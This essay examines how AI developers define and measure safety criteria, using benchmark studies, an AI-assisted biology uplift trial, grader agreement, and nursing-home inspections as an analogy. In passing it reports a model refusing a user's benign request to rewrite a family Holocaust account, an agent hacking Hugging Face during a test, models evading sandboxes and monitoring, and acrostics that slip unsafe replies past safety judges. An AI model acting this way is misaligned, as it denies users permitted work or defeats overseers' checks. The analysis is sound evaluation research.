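The proposal answers much of the objection about rewriting, because lawmakers would put off the expensive drafting until a rule was likely to last. But it depends heavily on regulators having the staff and access to question a developer's reading of "safe and secure". If they lack either, the developer interprets its own criterion, as it does now.

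Different criteria could also become rules at different times. Among the 12 frameworks, the highest score was 74% for security measures and 40% for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow established cybersecurity practices but have no equivalent precedents for misuse safeguards. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%. Lawmakers could therefore write fairly exact rules for protecting model weights now, and use principles for loss of control until researchers know what to require.

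A developer that wants to keep its discretion can always say the science isn't ready. Lawmakers could respond by setting a date for each principle, after which developers must either propose a measurable rule or explain publicly why they can't.

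## The view that the concept must be defined before it is measured

Researchers who study measurement would say that a developer should decide what "safe" means, and check whether a test measures it, before choosing a cut-off. A developer that requires a refusal rate of at least 90% in a named test may not know what that score shows. The test might contain only clumsy requests that no serious attacker would send, or the model might reach 90% by refusing anything that mentions chemistry.

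Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this criticism of AI evaluation in general. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring things like democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. AI evaluators face the same difficulty, but they often go straight from a loose word to a test, so they decide at the same time what the word means in that evaluation and how to measure it. Outsiders see the test and have to guess at the meaning.

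Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale is a valid measure of weight but a poor measure of health, even if it gives the same reading every time.

### From a word to a score

In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described four levels of measurement: the background concept, the systematised concept, the indicators and the scores. Wallach and colleagues use a slightly modified version. Their main example is text that demeans social groups, which is one thing people may mean when they call a chatbot's output "harmful".

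The background concept is everything people mean by a term. For "demeaning text", it covers every social group and every opinion about what demeans people.

The systematised concept is an explicit definition that evaluators select from all this. They might limit it to text that dehumanises or offends women, people over 40 or people with disabilities, or that threatens their sense of security or dignity. That definition is still too loose for counting instances, so the evaluators have to connect it to something they can observe. They might list linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease.

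The indicators are the quantities that evaluators record, here the number of times each pattern occurs. Adcock and Collier also used "indicators" for the procedures that produce the numbers. Wallach and colleagues call those procedures "measurement instruments". The instruments include the guidelines for human annotators and the rule for adding up the counts. The scores are the results, such as a 3 for a reply that compares older people to an animal once and to a disease twice.

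A developer could treat "safe" in the same way. Suppose it defines a chatbot as safe in biology if untrained people can't use it to learn any step in making a pathogen that they couldn't find online within a day. Virologists find such a step in 15 of the chatbot's answers to 500 requests, a score of 3%. A critic who thinks trained biologists are the main danger can object to the definition, and one who thinks the virologists were too lenient can object to the procedure. If the developer had published only the 3%, the two critics might not have realised they were objecting to different things.

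Without this separation, people who apply a test may have to fill in the definition themselves. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models stereotype people, relied on crowdworkers and gave only a general definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide whether a factually true generalisation counts as one. Tests of whether a model repeats its training data word for word involve a similar choice. Somebody has to decide whether a matching passage must be at least 30 tokens (words or parts of words) long to count, or at least 50, and the answer could matter in a copyright dispute.

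Measurement theorists think different systems may need different definitions and tests. Wallach and colleagues say that evaluators must check a test's validity again whenever they use it in a new context, and that practical problems often lead evaluators to revise the definition. This leaves room for the case-by-case judgement that defenders of precedent want. But a developer that redefines "safe" after seeing a disappointing score should apply the new definition to its earlier models too. Otherwise, the new definition may be just an ad hoc reading.

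This approach also leaves some words underspecified. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there are "no definitive answers" about when a measurement is "sufficiently valid". They ask for stronger evidence when more is at stake. That is sensible, but it is a standard in the legal sense rather than a rule, so people still have to interpret it case by case.

### How often benchmarks define what they measure

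In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how common these problems are. They searched for new language model benchmarks in 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A language model did part of the screening, and 29 experts then reviewed the 445 articles that remained.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. That leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition (0.782 × 0.522 ≈ 0.41). Benchmarks of alignment often had contested targets such as "harmlessness". Of all the articles, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who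 coded the same articles agreed only moderately. The review covers academic benchmarks, so it doesn't show how carefully developers define concepts in their private tests.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and many reused whatever material was available. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how well the model handles large numbers.

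Safety tests for agents (AI systems that can use tools) define even less. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) surveyed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks. In 49 of them (61%), the designers gave the agent no safety requirements and expected it to follow common sense. Another 19 gave only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining key terms such as "unsafe". Only seven (9%) stated requirements specific enough to verify from a record of the agent's actions. For example, one requirement was that an airline agent can't help with a booking if the customer has already flown part of it. The remaining five benchmarks were unclear.

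There is sometimes a good reason to leave a requirement unstated. One benchmark tests whether an agent will refuse to forge a passport, and telling the agent to refuse would partly defeat the purpose. But the designers' idea of common sense then becomes the definition of safety, and designers disagree, so behavior that passes one benchmark could fail another. One requires an agent to always ask before sharing private information, while another lets it share confidential information in "suitable" social contexts. A third counts an agent as unsafe if it follows instructions too rigidly and ignores what the user wants, although a hospital might prefer rigid obedience from an agent that updates medical records.

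The five benchmarks with verifiable rules that apply across tasks all concern agents with a narrow job. It is much easier to list what an airline agent must not do than what an agent that can browse the web, edit files and send emails must not do. However, 20 of the 25 benchmarks for narrow agents also lacked such rules, so difficulty can't fully explain their absence.

### Tests that share a name

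If two tests measure the same concept, models that do well on one should usually do well on the other. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks with unusable results and compared the models' rankings on the other 48.

Tests of the same safety concept often ranked models differently, and for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between rankings were close to zero or negative. Among capability tests, however, rankings on "reasoning" tests agreed with rankings on "knowledge" tests about as well as rankings within each group agreed with each other, which suggests that the two kinds of test don't measure separate abilities.

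BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, may measure reasoning ability instead. Its accuracy score is often the only result on bias that companies report when they release a model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. A company could therefore improve its bias score by making its model better at reading comprehension.

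Desai and colleagues interpret the weak correlations cautiously. The tests may be bad, or "bias" may cover several separate things that no single ranking should be expected to capture. Nobody can tell which explanation is right if the tests' designers never said what they meant by bias. The comparison also does not account for general ability, which may raise scores on many tests at once and so make different concepts look alike.

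The definition of "safe" can reverse a ranking of models. Models that were better at refusing dangerous requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. Developers who count only refusals will therefore favour models that would be marked down if excessive caution also counted.

### The same questions in two formats

Even a fixed set of questions can give different results depending on how evaluators ask them. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) took 220 questions from five benchmarks and gave each to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats, collecting 4,400 responses.

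Models gave the safe answer more often on all three safety benchmarks when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list. The rate rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ, and from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The largest change was on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, where the rate of independent answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%. On a general knowledge test, the models did worse without the list.

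Suppose a developer had promised to release only models that resist sycophancy at least half the time. The table shows the results under this invented cut-off.

| Model | Multiple choice | Own words | Verdict at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | passes both |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | fails, then passes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | fails, then passes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | fails both |
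| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | fails both |

For two of the five models, the verdict depends on the format. Raising the cut-off for the easier format wouldn't fully solve the problem, because GPT-5.2 does better than Opus 4.6 in one format and worse in the other. The developer has to decide which format is closer to what it means by sycophancy. People mostly talk to chatbots without offering them a list of answers, which is a reason to prefer the open format, but the multiple-choice format might be a better match for a model that chooses between fixed options inside a company's software.

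The comparison changes both the question format and the scoring method. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open ones, so some of the gap may come from the judge. Gringras accepts this and attributes the gap to the whole procedure, not to any change in the models' underlying safety. He also discloses that he built the tests mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and asks for an independent team to repeat them. These caveats don't help a developer that has promised "50% on sycophancy" without specifying the format or the scoring method.

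The larger part of the study, with 60,112 scored responses, shows how a change in format can look like a change in safety. Developers often connect several copies of a model so that each handles part of a task. When Gringras did this in one common way, the average safety score fell by 7.3 percentage points. But the copies that did the work almost never received the list of possible answers, because the model dropped it when dividing up the task. Putting the list back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none for a fifth. A reviewer who saw only the average might have concluded that the arrangement made the models much less safe, when part of the drop probably came from the missing list, which changed the test.

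### "Meaningful uplift" in a biology laboratory

The largest public trial of uplift in a laboratory illustrates how much depends on what developers mean by "meaningful" uplift in their biological thresholds.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants got no instructions for the tasks and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did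 not know which group had produced them.

Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure as whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial showed no sign of uplift on that measure.

Other measures give a different impression. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks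 and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore range from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

The next table lists possible operationalisations of "meaningful uplift", each a test, score and cut-off chosen to stand for the concept. The cut-offs in the last four rows are illustrative.

| "Meaningful uplift" means that | Result | Verdict |
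|---|---|---|
| significantly more novices finish all three core tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | no |
| significantly more novices succeed at one or more of the individual tasks | largest gap 68.8% to 55.3%, P = 0.059 | no |
| the same, counting only those who attended nearly every session | cell growing 79.7% to 62.5%, P = 0.025 | yes |
| the best estimate for a typical task is at least 1.25 times | 1.42 times | yes |
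| we can be 95% sure that AI helps with a typical task | 85.5% sure | no |
| we can't rule out that AI doubles success on a typical task | interval reaches 2.62 times | yes |
| novices with AI get further through most steps | ahead at 21 of 22 steps | yes |

A developer could quote correct figures from this trial to show either that the models provided meaningful uplift or that they did not. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what "meaningful novice uplift" is. Registering their main measure prevented them from picking a favourable one afterwards, but a developer who reads the results can still do so.

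The third row is weaker evidence than the others because it leaves out people who dropped out and concerns one of several tasks that could have produced a significant result by chance. Which of the other rows is most relevant depends on the threat. The first is most relevant if the threat is a single beginner working alone for two months. If many people might try, with more time and money, getting further through the steps matters more, because some of them could finish later or find someone to help with the rest.

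More data would only partly resolve this. Far fewer people finished the core tasks than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even a precise definition, such as the earlier limit of 5 percentage points of uplift, would have left the answer uncertain. The measured difference on the core tasks was −1.4 points, with a rough 95% interval from about −9 to +6, which includes the limit. A trial with 10,000 people would narrow that interval greatly, but it could still show that AI helps novices through the early steps without helping them finish.

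The setting of a trial also matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a trial in which novices answered biology problems on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The low end of that interval is just above the highest value for a typical task in the laboratory trial. The two trials don't contradict each other, because they measured different outcomes, but both results are called "uplift". A company that used only the computer trial would probably reach a much more alarming conclusion than one that used only the laboratory trial.

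(Neither laboratory figure is a ceiling for current systems. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, since models and people's skill in using them are both improving.)

### Who chooses the definition

One objection is that a definition can conceal a value judgement. The fifth and sixth rows of the uplift table give opposite verdicts on the same estimate, because one requires proof that AI helps and the other proof that it doesn't help much. Choosing between them means deciding whether the public or the developer should bear the consequences of uncertainty. Once a company writes one of them into its testing procedure, its staff can apply it as if it were a technical matter, and people who read only "no meaningful uplift" won't know that anyone made this choice.

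In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) finds the same problem in the definition of a catastrophe. She treats the first version of Anthropic's safety framework as a measurement model, in which test results are the indicators and the safety level given to a system is the score. The framework defined a catastrophe partly as thousands of deaths. Kasirzadeh asks what would justify setting the number at 10,000 or 100,000, and who has the authority to make a decision that depends on the value of human life. A company could also argue for a higher number to place its own model at a lower risk level.

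Wallach and colleagues reply that anyone who measures a contested concept includes some of its meanings and leaves out others, whether or not they write a definition. Without a written definition, those choices remain in the annotators' guidelines and the scoring code, where hardly anyone outside machine learning can find them. A definition in ordinary language lets policymakers, users and the people affected object before the testing starts. For instance, people with disabilities might point out that the definition's list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational", an omission engineers could easily overlook.

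This answers the charge of concealment well, as long as the developer publishes the definition, but it doesn't settle who should choose the definition. A company can invite objections to its definition of uplift, receive many, and still keep the one that suits it. Wallach and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing which groups a test covers gives lower priority to everyone else, and the resulting score will look just as exact to the people it leaves out.

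When people can't agree on a definition, a developer could report whether a model passes under each of the main definitions, as in the uplift table. If it passes under all of them, the disagreement doesn't affect that release. If it passes under only some, the developer has to say which definition it relied on and why.

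## Whether more specific criteria make graders agree

A developer that has settled on a definition still needs its graders to apply it in the same way, and more specific wording may not help. In a well-known comparison of nursing-home inspections, inspectors with a few vague standards appeared to agree far more often than inspectors with hundreds of precise rules. Most people expect the opposite, because two inspectors should find it easier to agree on whether a room measures ten square metres than on whether it is "homelike". Critics who want numbers and detailed commitments in safety frameworks rely partly on this expectation. Researchers later studied AI systems as graders, but most of them observed disagreement without changing the wording of the criteria.

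### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers are safe. Suppose two graders read the same 100 chatbot answers. Each marks 10 unsafe, and they give the same verdict on 84.

| | Second grader: safe | Second grader: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: safe | 82 | 8 |
| First grader: unsafe | 8 | 2 |

The graders' agreement rate of 84% is only two points higher than chance would produce, and they agree on only two unsafe answers. If each had marked 10 of the 100 answers unsafe at random, we would expect them to agree that 81 were safe (0.9 × 0.9 × 100) and that 1 was unsafe (0.1 × 0.1 × 100), for a total of 82.

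Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

Kappa is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. If each grader had marked 50 of 100 answers unsafe and they had still agreed on 84, they would be expected to agree on only 50 by chance, and kappa would be 0.68. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more graders. Researchers commonly call values between about 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate".

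### Thirty-one standards and five hundred rules

Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes in 1987, after a series of scandals. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another required a homelike environment. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the standards, which critics dismissed as "motherhood statements". American officials, by contrast, had responded to complaints about vague standards by splitting them into narrower ones. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal rules, and most American inspectors were checking over a thousand rules when state ones were included.

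Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, compared how consistently inspectors applied the two systems. They had expected the Australian standards to be unreliable and admit they were embarrassed to describe them to American regulators.

In the Australian study, one of two experienced nurses inspected each of 50 homes at the same time as the government's team, without discussing the standards with it. Both sides rated every standard "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". On the homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes, which rose to 94% after they compared notes. When the researchers added up each home's ratings, the total scores had a reliability coefficient of 0.93 (1 would be perfect consistency). Agreement was high even though fewer than half of the homes got a "met" on 12 of the 31 standards, and the graders agreed about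 failures as often as about passes.

The American figures come from three earlier studies in which two teams inspected the same homes.

| Homes | Time between visits | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in Wisconsin | about a month | both teams cited 8% of the 437 problems |
| 13 in New York and Massachusetts | none | both teams cited 58% of the problems |
| 21 in Tennessee | one day | the second team cited 25% of the rules that the first had cited |

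The contrast between the two countries is smaller than it looks, because the Australian percentages count all ratings, including passes, while the American ones count only problems. This difference has a large effect on the figures for the two graders of chatbot answers, who agreed on 84% of all answers but on only two (11%) of the 18 that at least one of them marked unsafe. Timing also matters, since the best American result came from the study in which both teams visited at the same time, as they did in Australia.

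A small study within the United States avoids some of these problems. Two-person teams of nursing-home professionals rated nine Wisconsin homes on just 11 criteria, and their reliability was 0.78. In a larger sample of 65 homes, scores on this measure barely correlated (0.12) with the number of problems that government inspectors cited. Braithwaite and Braithwaite conclude that professionals can judge the quality of care reliably until they have to use hundreds of rules. That is plausible, but the number of citations may just be a poor measure of the quality of care.

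Their explanation draws on the 103 inspections they watched in the two countries. Nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind, so American inspectors forgot many of them, and one said they used about 10% repeatedly. Inspectors usually decided that something was wrong and then looked for a rule to cite. An inappropriate use of restraints might break separate rules on restraints, doctors' orders and freedom of movement, so one team might cite one rule and another might cite three. Adding rules therefore gave inspectors more discretion. The Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards and list the evidence for and against each.

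The way inspectors gathered evidence also mattered. American inspectors had to follow long procedures and, until 1990, to study a random sample of residents. They ran out of time, and different inspectors skipped different parts. Some secretly added neglected-looking residents to the sample. Homes also learned what inspectors counted. If inspectors counted attendance at activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents.

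Australian inspectors made subjective standards easier to apply by following their own leads and asking residents what they thought. Two inspectors may never agree on what counts as nice food, but they can agree on whether the residents like it. A developer could similarly replace "Is this reply upsetting?" with "Did the people who received it find it upsetting?" The second question is just as subjective, but it specifies whose opinion counts.

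The comparison cannot isolate the effect of wording, because the two countries also differed in the number of rules, the inspection procedures and the training. For example, 93% of the directors of Australian nursing homes had attended a course on the standards. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that their hypothesis "may simply not be true", since all the studies were small and had design flaws. They also consider the objection that the result is a statistical artefact, because inspectors who notice the same problem have many more places to record it when there are 500 rules. They answer that this does not help a home that has been treated inconsistently. The objection is more serious for release decisions, because two reviewers who would block a model under different clauses still agree on the outcome.

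Their fieldwork also suggested that Australian inspectors from different states rated homes quite differently. If so, the inspectors may have agreed largely because they had trained together, and inspectors who had not might agree much less when applying the same words. Similarly, if AI developers each train their own reviewers on "sufficiently minimize", reviewers could agree with their colleagues but not with reviewers at other developers.

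A British study of 48 residential care homes found a reliability of 0.38, between the figures for the two countries. Reliability rose to 0.67 when the researchers kept only the items that raters scored consistently. Shortening the list therefore helped, but perhaps only because it removed the least consistently scored items. A later book, *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), extended the comparison to England and added unpublished data from all three countries.

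### Rewriting principles for AI models

When AI systems are the graders, researchers can change one sentence and keep everything else the same. Luxi He and colleagues did this in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They selected the five rules that caused the most disagreement from a set of 56 adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. One language model judged whether chatbot conversations complied with each rule, using twelve methods of interpretation that the researchers adapted from law, such as sticking closely to the rule's words or following its purpose. A second model proposed small changes to the rules, and the researchers looked for versions that reduced disagreement.

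The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all twelve readings give the same verdict and 1 when they split six to six. An eleven-to-one split gives about 0.41. The table abbreviates the rules and shows the average entropy over 5,000 conversations that the researchers had not used to revise them.

| Original: a reply must ... | Entropy | Rewritten: a reply must ... | Entropy |
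|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | not infringe them | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | not contain content that violates it | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
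| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.016 |

Rewriting the rules clearly helped by this measure, but the new rules are hardly more specific, since none adds a number, a definition or an example. Three of them ban an action where the original required one. For example, a literal reader might fail a soup recipe under a rule that requires opposing torture, but the recipe would clearly pass a rule against promoting torture. Most ordinary conversations are just as easy to judge under the new rule, which may explain much of the improvement.

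Entropy also doesn't correct for chance agreement. If almost every reply passes a rule, the twelve readings will almost always agree, just as two graders who each mark one answer in 100 unsafe must agree on at least 98. A harder test would include many replies that should fail.

Rewriting a rule may also change what it requires. Seven people compared the old and new versions, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the rewrites shown here. Yet a ban on promoting torture is weaker than a duty to oppose it, and He et al. use this pair of phrases to illustrate how meaning can shift. (The paper's text and its list of rewrites disagree about which phrase came first.) If the ban replaced the duty, models would no longer have to speak out against torture, even if graders agreed more often. He et al. accept that consistency does not guarantee that a rule still expresses its maker's intent.

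In a second experiment, the researchers kept the wording the same and used five different models as judges. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. The researchers then told all five models to use the same method of interpretation for the five rules that had divided them most. Disagreement usually fell, although for some rules only a few of the methods helped. A developer can therefore make graders more consistent by telling them how to read a criterion, much as Australian inspectors learned to read theirs.

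### Three judges with the same specification

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, contains specific rules and worked examples as well as general principles. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the whole document to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked them whether 5,000 replies from OpenAI's models complied with it. They did not vary the wording of the document, so they could measure how much the three models disagreed when given a detailed text, but not whether a different text would have reduced the disagreement.

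Pairs of judges agreed on 68%, 72% and 77% of the replies, or about 72% on average. Claude objected to 48% of the replies and the other two to about 36% each. At those rates, chance alone would produce agreement on about 52%, so Fleiss' kappa is

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

This agreement is moderate, but the researchers deliberately generated difficult requests that force a model to choose between two values. Judges would probably find everyday conversations easier to grade.

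Zhang and colleagues checked the disputed cases and attribute most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the Model Spec rather than to carelessness. In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini approved the refusal, citing a passage that lets a model push back when a request goes against the user's own interests. Claude objected, citing an exception that lets users transform their own material. Neither passage is especially vague, but the judges disagreed about which one mattered, as American inspectors could when several rules covered the same problem.

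In another case, a user asked for a bank's secret loan formula and received a simplified teaching example. Claude approved the reply because it was educational and revealed nothing confidential, but o3 treated it as financial advice and objected that it lacked a disclaimer. A drafter could settle this dispute by stating whether teaching examples need a disclaimer, and Zhang and colleagues recommend such clarifications. They did not test a revised document, though, and each new clause would give judges another they could choose to cite.

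How evaluators combine the judges' verdicts can matter more than small changes in wording. The researchers looked at scenarios in which five OpenAI models gave very different answers. All five models broke the Model Spec in 9.7% of these scenarios by majority vote of the judges, and in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough.

Models can score low on a policy by breaking a clear rule, so a low score does not by itself show that the policy is underspecified. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, used an automated rater to score models under ten short written policies. The average was 95.7% for misinformation but 24.3% for privacy and impersonation, which he describes as one of the "more complex or underspecified domains". Yet his privacy policy is about as detailed as his misinformation policy. Contreras was presenting his own company's evaluation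 tool, and he did not compare different wordings of the policies.

### Disagreement about values

Graders can also disagree because they want different things from a model. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied two collections of paired chatbot replies, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, in which people had chosen the better or safer reply. The researchers asked GPT-4o which reply each of 21 principles, such as being helpful or rejecting cruelty, favoured. They counted a consensus when at least one principle favoured one reply and none favoured the other. In Anthropic's collection, people went against the consensus in 28.9% of such cases. In Peking University's, the figure was 14% to 20%, depending on whether people were judging safety, helpfulness or general quality.

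A coin toss would differ from the consensus half the time. Corrected for this, agreement is about 0.42 for Anthropic's collection and 0.71 for general quality in the other collection.

Buyl and colleagues call these departures arbitrary, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) instead describes them as misreading or ignoring the text. Neither description seems quite right, because the people had not been given these 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let its workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The consensus also depended on GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles. When GPT-4o chose between the replies, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, since it was being compared with its own judgements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 7% to 9% of cases.

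Buyl and colleagues did not vary the wording in this study either, but they expect that making principles more specific will often replace conflicts with cases that no principle covers. They also expect that adding principles to cover those cases will create new conflicts. For example, when a tired user asks a chatbot for health advice, a principle of referring people to experts favours "see a doctor", while a principle of reducing anxiety favours reassurance. Drafters could remove the conflict by limiting the first principle to emergencies and the second to people with a diagnosed anxiety disorder, but then neither would apply and the grader would have no guidance.

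In 2022 Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished two ways of collecting human judgements. In the prescriptive approach, everyone applies the same written guidelines, so disagreement points to a grader's mistake or a gap in the guidelines. In the descriptive approach, people give their own opinions, and their disagreement is part of the finding. In a small experiment on hateful posts, people with detailed guidelines agreed much more than people who gave their own opinions. Specific guidance can therefore make human graders more consistent, although the two groups were answering different questions.

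DICES, a 2023 dataset, takes the descriptive approach to chatbot safety. Many people of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds rated the same conversations. The dataset keeps their individual ratings so that researchers can see whether some groups find a reply unsafe when others do not, which a majority vote would hide.

Safety criteria raise both kinds of question. Whether a model has exceeded a given limit on risk is a prescriptive question, and good guidelines should make reviewers agree about it. But guidelines can't settle where the limit should be, because that depends partly on what people value.

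### Five values for the Model Spec

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to CNA, the company wants to help models apply human values in unfamiliar situations while remaining subject to human oversight. It treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, which means working out what people intend and value rather than just following their instructions literally. The change followed closer scrutiny of AI alignment after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face during a test.

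These reasons resemble Hart's argument that drafters can't foresee every case. They concern how models behave rather than whether graders agree. The Australian experience gives some hope that graders could manage five values more easily than a long list of rules, but Australian inspectors discussed their evidence with colleagues, whereas the AI judges in these studies worked alone. The values can also conflict. For example, a judge who wanted the model to rewrite the Holocaust account could appeal to human agency, and one who supported the refusal could appeal to care.

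OpenAI could test whether the new Model Spec makes judges agree more, with fairly little effort, by giving the same judges the same 5,000 replies under the old and new versions and comparing the two kappas. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, but it could run this test now because the test measures agreement between the judges.

### When graders agree and are wrong

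Braithwaite and Braithwaite compare reliable but mistaken inspections to a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long. They thought Australian inspections had this fault in some areas. To check that residents controlled their own money, inspectors asked staff about the home's system, looked at some documents, and asked residents and visitors whether there were problems. Inspectors who did this tended to agree. A team that audited the accounts might have discovered fraud, and would then have been right to disagree with the others. American inspections often found mistakes in 10% or more of the medicines staff gave out, a problem the first Australian visits consistently missed.

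AI judges can also miss the same problems as one another. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automated safety judges with reference labels for 37,660 replies to risky questions in Chinese. The replies came from four models, which each answered 538 plain questions and 8,877 versions that the researchers disguised in various ways. The labels follow an unpublished internal safety policy. The researchers did not vary the policy's wording, so the study can't show whether a clearer policy would have helped.

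On the disguised questions, no judge both caught the most unsafe replies and wrongly flagged the fewest safe ones. Acrostics, which spell out a message with the first character of each line or similar unit, made all seven judges catch fewer unsafe replies. If 20 of 100 unsafe replies contain acrostics and two judges miss only those 20, the judges agree perfectly even though both are wrong about a fifth of the replies. Adding a third judge with the same weakness would make the result look more trustworthy without making it more accurate.

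The plain questions have the opposite problem, because a useless judge can score high on them. Only 0.9% to 3.4% of the replies were unsafe, depending on the model. A judge that called every reply safe would therefore match the reference labels about 97% to 99% of the time, excluding disputed replies, but its kappa would be 0.

The reference labels are themselves based on agreement. Several models voted on each reply, and three safety experts then checked samples without seeing the existing labels. Yang and colleagues label some replies "disputed" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", which is an honest way to treat cases the policy doesn't settle.

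A developer could also test its human reviewers on cases with known answers. For instance, it could remove a model's safeguards and mix the resulting evidence in with the evidence for real release decisions. Reviewers who called that model's safeguards sufficient would be wrong, even if they all agreed. This works only for clear cases, because a borderline model may have no correct verdict.

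## Whether developers read their criteria the same way for each system

A company's reviewers may agree about each model and still read the criterion more leniently for the next one. Outsiders can check for this by comparing the company's determinations across models. OpenAI has explained its disputed determinations on GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra in some detail. Critics have also accused xAI and Google of bending their criteria, and Anthropic made a close judgment about biological weapons, but less is public about these companies' reasons.

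### GPT-5.3-Codex and the two columns of a table

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). People soon disagreed about which safeguards this required.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a table that lists the risk from each capability level in one column and the safeguards in another. The safeguards for a High cyber capability include protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment". The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy, but according to the risk column, a model that can get past sandboxes and monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk.

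On the unconditional reading, OpenAI needs these safeguards whenever it uses a High-cyber model widely inside the company. The risk column gives the reason for the requirement but doesn't limit when it applies. Similarly, a warehouse might ban lighters because it stores fireworks, and the ban would still apply when its shelves were empty.

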